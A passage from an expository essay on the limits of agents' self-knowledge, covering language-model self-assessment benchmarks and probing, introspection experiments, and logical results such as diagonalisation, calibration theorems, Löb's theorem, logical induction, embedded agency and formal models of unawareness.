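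The results are better under narrower conditions. For example, a program can learn to detect unfamiliar images that differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) relaxes the standard by letting the amount of training data a program needs vary from case to case. Several negative results then become positive, but some remain even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. A detector's designer has to assume something about how unfamiliar inputs will differ from familiar ones, and the detector may fail if that assumption is wrong.

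### Asking language models what they can answer

Nobody has comparable guarantees for language models, so researchers measure how well the models distinguish what they know from what they do not. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) states its main finding in its title. *Search2Skill* (Ye, Lan and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes models as largely, but not perfectly, aware of the limits of their abilities.

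*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models released in 2024 and 2025 on 453 expert-level questions. After a model answered a question, the researchers asked it in a separate conversation whether it thought it could solve that question. The model scored a point if it said yes and had answered correctly, or said no and had answered wrongly.

This score can be misleading. A model that gets 20% of the questions right could score 80% by predicting failure on every question, without distinguishing those it can solve from those it can't. In a companion task, the models gave their confidence in each answer as a percentage. Calibration has the same weakness, because a model that gets 20% right would be perfectly calibrated if it gave 20% every time.

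*AwarenessBench* also reports that people are far ahead of most models in "self-awareness", with the lowest-scoring of three human groups 50.6% above the median model. But the human scores rest on only two tasks. In one, recognising one's own writing, the researchers assumed full marks for every human group because three people in a pilot made no mistakes. The other was the knowledge task, and people answered only 15 of its questions. The comparison is therefore weak evidence on whether people are better than models at knowing what they know.

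A model's behaviour may be better evidence of whether it can recognise its limits than its self-reports are. Ye and colleagues let four Qwen3 models choose between answering science questions directly and searching for information first, much as Call's apes could look into the tubes before choosing. All four models searched 27 to 36 percentage points more often on questions they went on to get wrong, and most of the searches were on questions where they were needed. However, the models may have been reacting to signs of difficulty in the questions, such as rare technical terms, without detecting anything about themselves.

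When a model searched and still failed, it also had to name the capability it lacked. A larger model that could see the correct solution made its own diagnosis. Counting failed questions as solved whenever the two diagnoses matched would have raised accuracy by about 14 percentage points on average. This is some evidence that models can identify which capability they lack, though the larger model came from the same family and may have shared their misconceptions.

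### Recognising a limit and acting on it

A model may correctly judge what it can do and then fail to act on that judgement. Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, tested for this with 18 models and 1,076 tasks. Some tasks required an outside tool, such as a live weather service. Others, such as translating a text, needed only the model's own abilities, and the rest combined the two. In one condition the model could only list the tools it would need, and in the other it could carry out the task and use any tools it chose.

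When a task did require tools, every model's list agreed almost perfectly with the correct one. But a model that always asks for tools would also do well on those tasks. GPT-4.1 scored 99% on them, yet it recognised only 27% of the tasks that required no tool at all. Results for some of the other models on the 398 tasks that required no tool were as follows:

| Model | Said no tool was needed | Used no tool | Said none was needed but used one anyway | Solved the task |
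|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 59% | 39% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 33% | 45% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 45% | 14% | 42% | 96% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 41% | 22% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33% | 17% | 25% | 83% |
| Qwen3-Max | 13% | 19% | 7% | 96% |

GPT-5.5 said that no tool was needed and then used one on almost half of these tasks. It was better at judging what it needed (monitoring) than at acting on that judgement (control). On the mixed tasks, which were harder still, GPT-5 listed the right tools but then used the wrong set 74% of the time, although no task involved more than three tools. Models also did worse when each step depended on the one before, which suggests that they would struggle with longer projects.

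Li, Yue and colleagues treat unnecessary tool calls as errors, but the last column of the table gives some reason to doubt that they are. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used tools on 86% of the tasks that supposedly required none, and it solved 96% of them. GPT-5 used tools on far fewer of these tasks and solved only 61%. Some of the extra calls may have been useful checks, like the ravens' quick looks into tubes they had just seen someone fill. GPT-5 also had an advantage, because the researchers had run it on the tasks while building the test and kept only those on which it used tools as they thought it should.

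### What the internal states contain

Researchers can also look for signs of ignorance before a model starts to answer. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) asked five openly available models about each of 791,060 facts about Arab culture from Arabic Wikipedia, eight times each in Arabic and English. They counted a fact as known to a model if at least 75% of its answers were right, and as unknown if fewer than 25% were. Depending on the model and the language, 67% to 93% of the facts were unknown. Most of these facts are obscure, so the figures do not measure how often models fail on everyday questions.

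For three of the models, they then built a *linear probe*, a formula that computes a weighted sum of the numbers inside a model after it has read the question but before it begins to answer. Given one known and one unknown fact, the probe scored the known one higher 89% to 95% of the time. Formulas based only on the length of the question or the popularity of the topic did so at most 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The test was relatively easy because the unknown facts were ones that the model had got wrong all eight times, and it excluded facts that a model gets right only sometimes.

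The models used this information unevenly. When Llama 3.1 did not know a fact, it said so 51.5% of the time in Arabic but only 5.0% of the time in English, although the probe could separate known from unknown facts in a sample covering both languages. All five models admitted ignorance more often in Arabic than in English. Evidently, a model can contain a clear sign that it lacks an answer and still give a wrong one.

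A system could use such a sign to decide when to refuse. In a simulation by Aijaz and colleagues, a system that first estimated whether it knew a fact gave 56 times fewer false answers, while its accuracy fell by about 1.6 percentage points. The trade-off would probably be worse on ordinary questions, where a model knows more of the answers and so would withhold more correct ones by refusing.

Developers can train a model to admit ignorance. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) describes a method in which researchers check whether a model ever answers a question correctly. If it never does, they train it to put a marker meaning "I don't know" after its answer. The model learns when to use the marker from the researchers' record of its failures, so they need questions whose answers they already know.

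Telling known from unknown does not require introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) mentions earlier research that identified circuits involved in distinguishing known from unknown entities. Such a circuit might allow an answer when it responds to a famous footballer's name, and trigger "I don't know" when the name is unfamiliar. It would be detecting that the name is familiar, as a person does with a face, and would not have to represent the model's own knowledge. It could also fail predictably. If someone asked where the footballer's grandmother was born, the model might guess because his name would still be familiar.

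The gaps in one model's knowledge also predict many of the gaps in another's. Aijaz and colleagues found that 76% to 99% of the facts unknown to one model were also unknown to a model from another family. Most facts in the collection were unknown to every model, so this was only 4 to 22 percentage points better than assuming that the second model knew nothing. But the overlap means that some apparent self-knowledge could be general knowledge about which facts models tend to lack.

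Lindsey sets four conditions for introspection. A model's description of its internal state must be accurate and must depend on that state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. The dependence must be internal, which rules out a model that infers its state from what it has already written. Finally, the model must represent the state as one of its own states, not merely turn it into words. A familiarity circuit that triggers the words "I don't know" could meet the first three conditions but not the fourth.

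To test for introspection, Lindsey altered the internal activity of several Claude models. In one example, Lindsey recorded a model's activity while it read text in capital letters, subtracted its activity on a comparison text, and added the difference to its activity during a later conversation. The model had to say whether it noticed an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time when the injection had the right location and strength. They could notice the injection before they had written anything that would reveal the concept.

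These successes are evidence that a report can depend on an internal state. Lindsey did not demonstrate the fourth condition directly and calls the ability highly unreliable. The experiment also tested whether a model could detect something that had been added. Recognising one's own ignorance means detecting that something is missing, and a model might be good at one but bad at the other.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, review the evidence and conclude that current models show only "quasi-introspection". Their standard is very high. A system must have a sufficiently complete description of its own workings and be able to simulate them. A model could fall far short of this and still be good at declining questions it would get wrong.

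### Gaps that no question points to

In nearly all of these tests, as in the animal experiments, someone else supplied the question. The Qwen3 models had to identify for themselves what they were missing, but only after a question had made it clear that something was missing.

Out-of-distribution detection is a partial exception, because nobody tells the program what the unfamiliar inputs will look like. But the program can detect an unfamiliar input only if it receives one. The man who planned his driveway in a forbidden place had a plot that looked like any other, so a detector of unusual inputs would have had nothing to flag.

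A researcher could get closer by giving a model the man's plans and seeing whether it asks about city regulations. Many models probably would, because their training data includes a lot about building. Asking would help the man, but it would show only that the model knows about regulations, not that it recognises that its own list of possible problems is incomplete. It would be better evidence if the model set aside larger reserves wherever its earlier plans had left something out, as with the imagined monkeys and their food.

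Even then, the researcher could only penalise a model for omissions that somebody had noticed. Asking a second model to look for what the first one missed might not help much. Models trained on similar text lack many of the same facts, and if they also overlook the same possibilities, the second model would often approve the first one's plan without noticing the gap.

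## Why an agent cannot fully certify or predict itself

Logicians and statisticians have shown that no agent can fully prove that its way of forming beliefs is reliable, or fully work out in advance what it is going to do. An agent might try either of these if it cannot check whether its list of possibilities is complete. Most of the proofs use *diagonalisation*, which takes whatever the agent outputs and constructs a case that contradicts it.

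### A sequence that defeats its forecaster

Suppose a program forecasts a sequence of bits by giving, before each bit, the probability that it will be 1. An opponent who can run the same program sets the next bit to 1 if that probability is below one half, and to 0 otherwise.

One simple forecaster only counts. After r ones in n bits, it gives 1 a probability of (r + 1)/(n + 2). Against this forecaster, the opponent's rule produces the following:

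| Bits so far | Ones so far | Forecast for 1 | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2/5 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 3/7 | 1 |

The bits alternate forever. This pattern is easy to notice, but the forecaster never gives the bit that comes next a probability above one half. A better forecaster could also look for alternation, but the opponent would then run that forecaster and produce a different sequence.

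The philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument of this kind in 1963, against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. As Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction*, the argument shows that two reasonable requirements conflict. A universal forecaster should eventually detect every pattern that a program can produce, and it should itself be a program, since otherwise nobody could use it. But if the forecaster is a program, so is the opponent's rule, which runs the forecaster and picks the less expected bit. Any such forecaster therefore misses some pattern that a program can produce.

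The same is true of an agent that starts with a *prior*, an initial assignment of credences to all possible sequences. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) notes that any prior a program can compute gives probability zero to some sequence a program can compute. For an agent with such a prior, realisability, the assumption that the truth is among the agent's hypotheses, therefore fails in at least one world that follows a computable rule.

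In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a method that learns every computable pattern, but no program can carry it out. A program can only approximate the method's forecasts, with estimates that eventually become accurate. To announce a forecast on any given day, someone has to stop improving the estimate. Sterkenburg points out that if a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is a program, so the opponent can defeat it. A device that answers questions no program can answer wouldn't help either, because an opponent with the same device could defeat the forecaster in the same way.

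Legg shows in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that the defeating sequence is also hardly more complicated than the forecaster, if complexity is the length of the shortest program that does the job. A program can generate the sequence using the forecaster's code and a few extra instructions. A short program therefore cannot learn to predict every sequence of moderate complexity. For example, a forecaster able to learn every sequence up to a complexity of a million bits must itself be about a million bits long.

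### Predicting one's own next act

An agent cannot correctly predict its own action if it responds to the prediction by doing the opposite. Suppose a program controls a lamp and, before each decision, consults a forecast of what it is about to do. If the forecast is "on", it leaves the lamp off, and if the forecast is "off", it switches the lamp on. Any forecast the program receives before it decides will therefore be wrong. The program is still deterministic, and an observer could predict the lamp perfectly by keeping the prediction secret from the program.

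Few agents are as contrary as the lamp program. Suppose a woman's chance of going to a party falls as she becomes surer that she will go, because she stops making arrangements. If she gives herself a probability q of going, her real chance is 1 − q/2. There is still one accurate forecast, two thirds, because it makes her real chance 1 − 1/3, which is also two thirds. Whenever the real chance changes smoothly with the forecast, at least one forecast matches the chance it produces. The lamp program has no such forecast because its behaviour jumps from one extreme to the other.

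An agent may also be too slow to predict itself. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* argues that, even in a deterministic world with computable laws, a universal predictor would take too long to predict some of its own actions. Similarly, if someone can find out what she will decide only by thinking it through, she can't predict her decision before she makes it.

### Being certain of one's own calibration

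These arguments rely on an artificial opponent, and an agent might reply that real weather is not chosen to make its forecasts fail. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, showed that a coherent Bayesian agent must go further and be certain that its forecasts will be well calibrated in the long run.

The agent is a coherent Bayesian, so its credences obey the laws of probability and it revises them in the standard way as evidence comes in. Each day it gives a probability of rain for the next day, and then it learns whether it rained. Someone tests it on a set of days, chosen by any rule that relies only on what the agent knew the day before. Dawid proved that the agent must be certain that, if the test goes on forever, its average forecast on the chosen days will come to match the proportion of them that are rainy.

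This follows from what a forecast is. If the agent gives rain a probability of 0.3, then by its own credences the difference between the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none) and the forecast is zero on average, whatever happened on earlier days. Such errors cancel out over time, so after n test days the agent must expect its average error to have a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n), which is half a percentage point for 10,000 days.

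The problem arises when a forecaster's record is bad. Suppose that each day he names a temperature that he thinks the next day has an even chance of exceeding, and 80 of the first 100 days turn out hotter than his figure. By his own credences, each day was like a separate toss of a fair coin, so the probability of 80 or more such days was less than one in a billion. Most people would conclude that he sets his figures too low. But he knew his record when he chose tomorrow's figure, so that figure should already allow for it. He cannot coherently add, "I give it an even chance, but with my record the real chance must be higher."

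Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, found that a coherent forecaster who does not learn the results as he goes may expect to be miscalibrated. For example, a student answers 100 quiz questions and will see no results until the end. She thinks it equally likely that she is getting 90% of them right and that she is getting 50% right. Her credence in each answer is therefore 0.7, but she is sure that her score will not be close to 70. If she learned each result at once, she would soon discover which percentage was correct and adjust her later credences.

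Dawid was unhappy with his own theorem because he believed nobody should give zero probability to something that might well happen. He concluded that a forecaster should treat his own credences like statistical software, using them tentatively and replacing them if they perform badly. He admitted that this is incoherent, and that the replacement might do no better.

In a comment published with Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane answered that the certainty is less strange than it looks, because someone with a credence for every possible course of events has already decided how to respond to every possible record, including a terrible one. But Kadane also thought that no human could have such credences, because they would have to cover every future discovery and every new theory of the weather. On his account, the theorem therefore describes no actual person. It also does not apply to any agent that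 expects to think of new possibilities later.

Roush's *Second Guessing* drops a different assumption, that an agent knows its own beliefs perfectly and trusts them unconditionally. She treats an agent's confidence more like a thermometer reading, which may be too high or too low. The agent can correct it using evidence about its reliability, much as a sensible person adjusts for a poor track record.

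Dawid had left open whether any coherent forecaster could be calibrated whatever happened. Oakes's *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (1985) showed that none could, using an example in which the weather depends on the forecast. If the forecaster gives rain a probability x of one half or less, the real chance is x + 1/2. If x is more than one half, the real chance is 1 − x. Rain therefore follows a forecast of 30% on 80% of occasions and a forecast of 70% on 30% of occasions, and no forecast can match the real chance. A coherent forecaster is certain that his weather does not behave this way, but that certainty comes from his own credences and is not evidence about the weather.

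Later researchers found that a forecaster can get round this by choosing its forecasts partly at random. It can then be calibrated against any opponent who does not see the random choice beforehand. But calibration alone is weak evidence of foresight. On the alternating sequence, the counting forecaster's probabilities settle close to one half, and half of the bits are ones, so it would pass an ordinary calibration test. It fails only when tested on the bits that follow a 1, all of which are 0.

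### Belot's charge of arrogance

Belot (2013) argued in *Bayesian Orgulity* that the problem is much wider than calibration. In one version of his example, a Bayesian agent sees a sequence of bits one at a time and, after each bit, states her credence that the sequence eventually becomes all zeros. No finite number of bits can settle whether it does. Belot calls the agent open-minded if, whatever she has seen so far, some further bits would bring her credence to at least one half and others would bring it below one half.

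An opponent can keep an open-minded agent from ever settling whether a sequence of bits eventually becomes all zeros. He shows her bits that raise her credence that it does, such as a long run of zeros, then a jumble of zeros and ones that lowers it again, and he repeats this forever. The sequence never becomes all zeros, but she keeps changing her mind. An agent that is not open-minded avoids this only by making up her mind for good at some point, and she will then be wrong about some of the sequences that begin the same way.

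Belot shows that every prior fails on infinitely many sequences, and that for an open-minded agent failure is "typical" in a topological sense. This means that if two players take turns extending the sequence, each adding as many bits as they like, the second can keep the agent from ever settling on an answer, whatever the first does. Yet the laws of probability require the agent to be certain from the start that it will succeed.

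Belot objects that Bayesians alone cannot admit they might fail. He doesn't blame them for the failures themselves, which are just as common with other methods of answering the question. He thinks it would be reasonable to watch a system that may be chaotic or periodic, such as Saturn's moon Hyperion, without ever treating a finite set of observations as conclusive.

Belot's notion of "typical" should not cause much alarm, however. With probability 1, a fair coin produces a sequence in which the share of heads settles down to one half, yet such sequences are atypical by the topological standard, as Zaffora Blando notes in *Pride and Probability*. Failure can therefore be typical in Belot's sense without being probable. His result does show that an agent has to be certain she won't fail, when a little doubt would seem more sensible.

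Zaffora Blando lists several replies. Adam Elga, and later Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, suggested giving up *countable additivity*, the rule that, for an infinite list of mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. Suppose an agent gives a probability of one half to a bell never ringing and one half to it ringing some day, but zero to it first ringing on any particular day. Countable additivity forbids this, because the zeros add up to zero, not one half. Each silent day rules out only something she gave a probability of zero, so after a million silent days her credence that the bell will never ring is still one half. If the bell never rings, she will never come to believe it, and she can see this in advance.

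She is modest, but only because she has made herself unable to learn. *Deceptive Credences* (2020) adds that agents who give up countable additivity can do even worse, growing ever more certain of something false. Elga's reply still shows that self-doubt is logically compatible with a weaker form of coherence, but it does not give anyone a good reason to hold beliefs of this kind.

Weatherson, in *For Bayesians Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision*, proposes that an agent should have a set of credence functions instead of the single one in the standard theory. Each function gives probability 1 to its own convergence to the truth, but may give a high probability to the others' failure. If one function gives probability 1 to the sequence ending in zeros and another gives it probability 0, neither gives a high probability to both reaching the truth. The agent therefore need not be certain that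 her opinion as a whole will converge. This is a natural way to express doubt, though an agent whose functions differ widely may have no definite opinion to act on.

Of these replies, Weatherson's leaves the most room for ordinary self-doubt. Simon Huttegger proposes ignoring distinctions that would take infinitely many observations to draw. That removes Belot's example, but it also sets aside questions that seem meaningful, such as whether Hyperion's motion is periodic. Zaffora Blando's own results support a more limited version of the idea. For several classes of question whose answers finite data can approximate well, success is typical in Belot's sense too, but every sufficiently complex class contains questions for which it is not. Belot's charge therefore still applies to an agent that has precise, countably additive credences and faces one of these harder questions.

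### Proving that one's own proofs are sound

Even a reasoner that relied only on proof would face a limit on certifying itself. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, applies to any formal system that includes basic arithmetic and whose proofs a program can check. If such a system is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction such as 0 = 1, it cannot prove its own consistency.

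Martin Löb proved a more general result in 1955 about when an agent can prove that its own proofs are reliable. For any statement P, the agent's system can prove "if the system proves P, then P is true" only when it can already prove P. Gödel's result is the case where P is "0 = 1". Because 0 = 1 is false, "if the system proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to the claim that the system never proves 0 = 1. If the system could prove that claim, then by Löb's theorem it could also prove 0 = 1, and it would be inconsistent.

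This matters to an agent designing a successor to take over its work. Suppose the agent acts only on what it can prove, and the successor uses the same axioms. If the agent is consistent, Löb's theorem prevents it from proving in advance that everything the successor proves will be true. The agent can still check the successor's proofs one at a time, or give the successor weaker axioms that the agent can prove sound.

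Despite these theorems, a system with stronger axioms can often prove that a weaker one is consistent, though the stronger system's own consistency then remains in question. A system's proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence anyway, because an inconsistent system can prove every statement, including that it is consistent.

An agent can be very confident in its own reasoning without contradicting Gödel's or Löb's work. Mathematicians have used the standard axioms of arithmetic for more than a century without finding a contradiction, and an agent could reasonably have a credence of 0.999 that there is none. A system of this kind can also prove that, if it is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, so such an agent can recognise this limit.

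Legg found a related limit. In any consistent formal system, there is a level of predictive power beyond which no one can prove that any particular forecaster has that power, even though such forecasters exist. Suppose someone could prove that a forecaster learns every sequence of complexity up to n. A short program could then search all proofs for one like this and output the forecaster. The program needs only the axioms, some search instructions and n, and a number around a million takes only 20 bits to write down. But a forecaster that learns every sequence of complexity up to a million must be about a million bits long, so no short program can output it, and the proof cannot exist. Legg estimates that for reasonable systems the limit lies at a complexity of around 1,000. As with Gödel's theorem, the limit comes from the axioms, so it applies equally to an agent assessing itself and to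 an outsider assessing it with the same axioms.

### A market in unproved claims

Since an agent cannot justify complete trust in itself by proof, researchers have looked for a sound way to be confident without proof. One method, *logical induction*, gives credences to mathematical claims that the agent has not yet proved or refuted. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues set it out at length in *Logical Induction* (2016) and summarised it in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017).

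The method works like a stock market. Each claim has a share that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if false, and the agent's credence is the share's price. If the credence is 0.5, anyone may buy or sell the share for 50 cents. The agent is a logical inductor if no trader who uses a reasonably fast program, and who can lose only a limited amount, can make unlimited profits from it over time.

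For example, an agent might not have calculated some distant digit of π, though each numeral from 0 to 9 has appeared about a tenth of the time so far. If the agent paid 30 cents for a share worth $1 if that digit is a 7, and did the same for many other digits, a trader could sell it the shares and gain an average of 20 cents on each. To prevent this, the agent has to move its price towards 10 cents.

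Long-run calibration comes about in the same way. If claims priced at 70 cents kept turning out true 90% of the time, and a fast program could pick them out, a trader would buy them and grow rich. Logical inductors also learn to trust their future beliefs. Roughly, such an agent's present credence in a claim, given that it will later be more than 70% confident of it, is about 70% or higher. The agent also becomes very confident that its axioms will produce no contradiction within any number of steps that a program can specify. This is compatible with Gödel's theorem because the agent has not proved that the axioms are consistent.

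The method also prevents the opponent from the start of this section from bankrupting the agent with the claim "today's price for this claim is below 50 cents", which is true if the agent sets a price below 50 cents and false otherwise. It does this by requiring traders to change their orders smoothly as the price changes. A trader who buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must then place no order at some price in between. As with the woman and her party, there is a balance point, here a price at which buy and sell orders balance, and the agent's price for the claim approaches 50 cents.

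*Logical Induction* uses this to build an agent that meets the standard. Each day, the agent combines a growing number of traders into a single "supertrader" and sets prices at which the supertrader would not trade. Every trader is eventually included, so none can profit without limit.

But "sooner or later" may mean after a very long time. The standard allows a trader to make any finite profit, however large. Someone could replace the agent's prices for the first million days with nonsense, and it would still be a logical inductor, because the standard depends only on long-run behaviour. The guarantee is therefore almost no help in judging how far to trust the agent today. Solomonoff's method has the same weakness, since nobody can tell on a given day how close an estimate has come. An agent with a decision to make needs a bound on its errors by a certain date, which usually requires assumptions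 about what kind of world it is in.

### Agents inside the world they predict

The agents so far have all been programs, but David Wolpert's theorem in *Physical limits of inference* (2007) applies to any physical device that answers yes-or-no questions about the world. His definition of such a device covers observing, predicting and remembering. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) gives the example of a person who asks herself whether some quantity will have a certain value, and decides on her answer beforehand. She can predict the quantity if, for every such question, there is a way of considering it that always leads her to the right answer.

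Wolpert proved that for every device there is some yes-or-no fact that it cannot infer. For example, a box that shows a green light for "yes" and a red one for "no" cannot correctly answer whether its light is about to be red. If it shows green, it has answered "yes" but the light is not red, and if it shows red, it has answered "no" but the light is red. The result does not depend on the device's speed or on the laws of physics. It is narrow, though, since a second box could answer the same question correctly. Wolpert remarks that such limits often don't matter, because people usually want a device to answer some particular set of questions.

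Size is a more practical difficulty. *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game from outside and can hold a complete model of the game in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to understand, so she is smaller than it and made of the same sort of parts. AIXI, which builds on Solomonoff's method to define a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent, resembles Alexei.

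Emmy cannot keep track of every detail of a world that contains her and anything else. If her memory holds 10 bits, it can be in 1,024 different states. A world of just 12 bits, including her, has 4,096 states. On average, each state of her memory has to stand for four states of the world, which she cannot tell apart. She can still have a description of herself, since programmers routinely write programs that print their own code. But she has to choose which details of the world to leave out before she knows which ones will matter.

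*The World Is Bigger!* (2025) makes this precise by treating the world as a universal computer that runs the agent as one of its computations. *Embedded Agency* divides the resulting difficulties into four problems for the agent: making decisions when it is part of what it reasons about, modelling a world larger than itself, delegating to successors, and keeping its own parts working towards the same goals. The limits from Löb's theorem belong to delegation.

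The problem is worse when the environment contains other agents. AIXI considers every environment in a certain broad class, but AIXI itself is too powerful to belong to that class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that an environment containing a second AIXI is therefore missing from the first one's hypotheses. The proofs that AIXI learns well assume that the true environment is among those hypotheses, so they don't apply in this case. Two such agents could each be excellent at predicting inanimate objects and still have no guarantee of predicting each other well.

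### What more computing power would change

A larger memory would let Emmy tell more states of the world apart, and a faster logical inductor would take account of more traders each day. More speed also makes it easier for an agent to predict anything slower than itself. But more speed would not help the box with two lights, and a consistent reasoner cannot prove its own consistency however fast it runs. Stronger axioms would let the reasoner prove that its old axioms were consistent, but not that the new ones are.

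Legg describes a single short program that can learn every sequence whose nth bit can be computed within 2^n steps. The program tries every possible explanation up to a certain length, which takes about 5 × 10^30 steps after only 50 bits. A machine performing a billion billion steps a second would need some 160,000 years. With unlimited computing power, though, the only sequences that could still defeat the program would take an extraordinary number of steps to produce.

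That is reassuring about the weather, which does not run the forecaster's program and then do the opposite, but much less so about anyone who can see the forecast. If the police publish a prediction of where burglaries will happen tonight, a burglar can go somewhere else without using a computer, and a more powerful police computer will not prevent this. The agent is in the same position as the burglar, because it can always read its own prediction before it acts.

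## Why an agent cannot name what it has not conceived

A woman has a jar of coins that she has never counted. The number of coins must be even or odd, so either "the number is even and I do not know that it is even" or "the number is odd and I do not know that it is odd" is true. She can be sure that one of these sentences is true, but she can never know which. If a friend counts the coins and tells her that the first sentence is true, she learns that the number is even, and the sentence stops being true.

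In 1963 the logician Frederic Fitch published a short proof that covers every case of this kind. Suppose the woman knows "p is true and I do not know p". Anyone who knows both halves of a statement knows each half, so she knows p, and she also knows that she does not know p. But nobody can know something false, so she does not know p. This is a contradiction, so she cannot know the original statement.

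In Fitch's own version, if there is a truth that nobody ever knows, then there is also a truth that nobody could know. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002), Fitch got the proof in 1945 from an anonymous referee, whom researchers identified only in 2005 as the logician Alonzo Church. The proof is a problem for philosophers who hold that every truth can be known, and some of them have responded by changing the rules of logic. Fitch's final conclusion doesn't follow in intuitionistic logic, one of the proposed replacements, but every step used here is still valid.

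The number of coins is a known unknown, whereas the man with the driveway never thought of the regulations at all. But his knowledge is limited in the same way. He may know that there is something he has not thought of, but he cannot know that it is the regulations, because he would have to think of them to know that. Economists found this surprisingly hard to express in their usual models of knowledge.

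### What Watson learns from silence

The usual model has a set of states, Ω, and a rule, P, that gives for each state the set of states the agent considers possible when that state is the true one. Economists call P a *possibility correspondence*. The agent knows an event if it holds in every state the agent considers possible. K(E) is the set of states in which the agent knows the event E, and ¬E is the set of states in which E does not hold.

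Dekel and colleagues illustrate the model with an embellished version of the Sherlock Holmes story, which they take from the economist John Geanakoplos. If a man had broken in, the dog would have barked, and if a dog had broken in, the cat would have howled. Watson hears neither sound. Holmes infers from the silence that nobody came, but Watson infers nothing from it.

| State | What Watson hears | States he considers possible |
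|---|---|---|
| a: a man broke in | The dog barks | a |
| b: a dog broke in | The cat howls | b |
| c: nobody broke in | Nothing | a, b and c |

When the dog barks, Watson knows that a man broke in. Otherwise he does not, so K({a}) = {a} and he lacks this knowledge in b and c. He knows that he lacks it only if he can rule out a, which he can do only in b, so K({b, c}) = {b}. In c, then, Watson does not know that a man broke in, and he does not know that he does not know it.

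This violates *negative introspection*, the rule that an agent who does not know something knows that she does not know it. Ordinary uncertainty does not violate the rule. If Watson had slept with earplugs in, he would consider all three states possible whatever happened, so he would never know that a man had broken in and would always know that he did not know. Several economists therefore hoped to represent unawareness by dropping negative introspection.

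However, negative introspection also fails for people who are merely overconfident. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (Holliday, 2024) describes an investor who believes he knows that a firm is profitable, when it is losing money and hiding this by fraud. He does not know that the firm is profitable, since it isn't, and he does not know that he does not know, even though he has thought about whether it is profitable. Rumsfeld's phrase about things "we don't know we don't know", if taken literally, also fails to separate overconfidence from unawareness, because it covers both the investor's mistake about profits and the type of fraud that never occurred to him.

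Watson's example has another problem. Suppose that in state c he is unaware of the possibility that a man broke in. He is aware of it in the other two states, so the event "Watson is unaware that a man might have broken in" is {c}. Watson never knows {c}, because even in state c he considers a and b possible too. It is therefore true in every state that he does not know {c}, and he knows whatever is true in every state. So according to the model, even in state c Watson knows that he does not know that he is unaware of a possible human intruder, which he could hardly know without thinking of a human intruder.

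### The theorem

Dekel and colleagues proved that the problem is not peculiar to Watson. They did not define unawareness in terms of knowledge. They let U(E) stand for the set of states in which the agent is unaware of E, and required only three things of it:

- *Plausibility*: an agent who is unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that she does not know E.
- *KU introspection*: an agent never knows that she is unaware of a specific event E.
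- *AU introspection*: an agent who is unaware of E is also unaware that she is unaware of E.

The reasoning behind KU introspection resembles Fitch's proof. If the man knew that he was unaware of the regulations, it would be true that he was unaware of them. But he would also be thinking about them, so he would be aware of them.

The theorem follows in four steps, where ⊆ means "is contained in" and ∅ is the empty set, which contains no states.

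1. By AU introspection, U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)).
2. By plausibility, applied to the event U(E), U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))).
3. By KU introspection, K(U(E)) = ∅, so ¬K(U(E)) = Ω.
4. Therefore U(E) ⊆ ¬K(Ω).

The last line means that an agent who is unaware of even one event does not know Ω, the event that is true in every state. So if the model includes *necessitation*, the rule that the agent always knows Ω, there is no state in which she is unaware of anything.

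*Monotonicity*, the rule that if E implies F, an agent who knows E also knows F, is nearly as damaging on its own. Every event implies Ω, so an agent who knew any event would also know Ω. But by line 4, an agent with any unawareness does not know Ω, so she knows nothing. For example, the man who overlooked the regulations would not know that he was building a house.

Every model that derives knowledge from a possibility correspondence, as Watson's does, obeys both rules. Dekel and colleagues also dropped the rules and found a model with three states, a, b and c, that meets the three requirements and leaves room for unawareness. Oddly, though, its agent in state c knows that the true state is a or c without knowing that it is a, b or c. They then added a very weak rule, that anyone who is aware of a possibility knows the obvious truths about it, such as "if the regulations forbid it, then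 they forbid it". With that rule, an agent who is unaware of one thing is again unaware of everything and knows nothing.

Step 3 causes the problem. Since the man can never know that he is unaware of the regulations, the sentence "he does not know that he is unaware of the regulations" is true in every state. So is "it is raining or it is not raining". In a standard model, sentences that are true in exactly the same states express the same event, so anyone who knows one knows the other. The man knows the sentence about rain, so in the model he also knows the one about the regulations, even though he has never thought of them.

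### Maps with different keys

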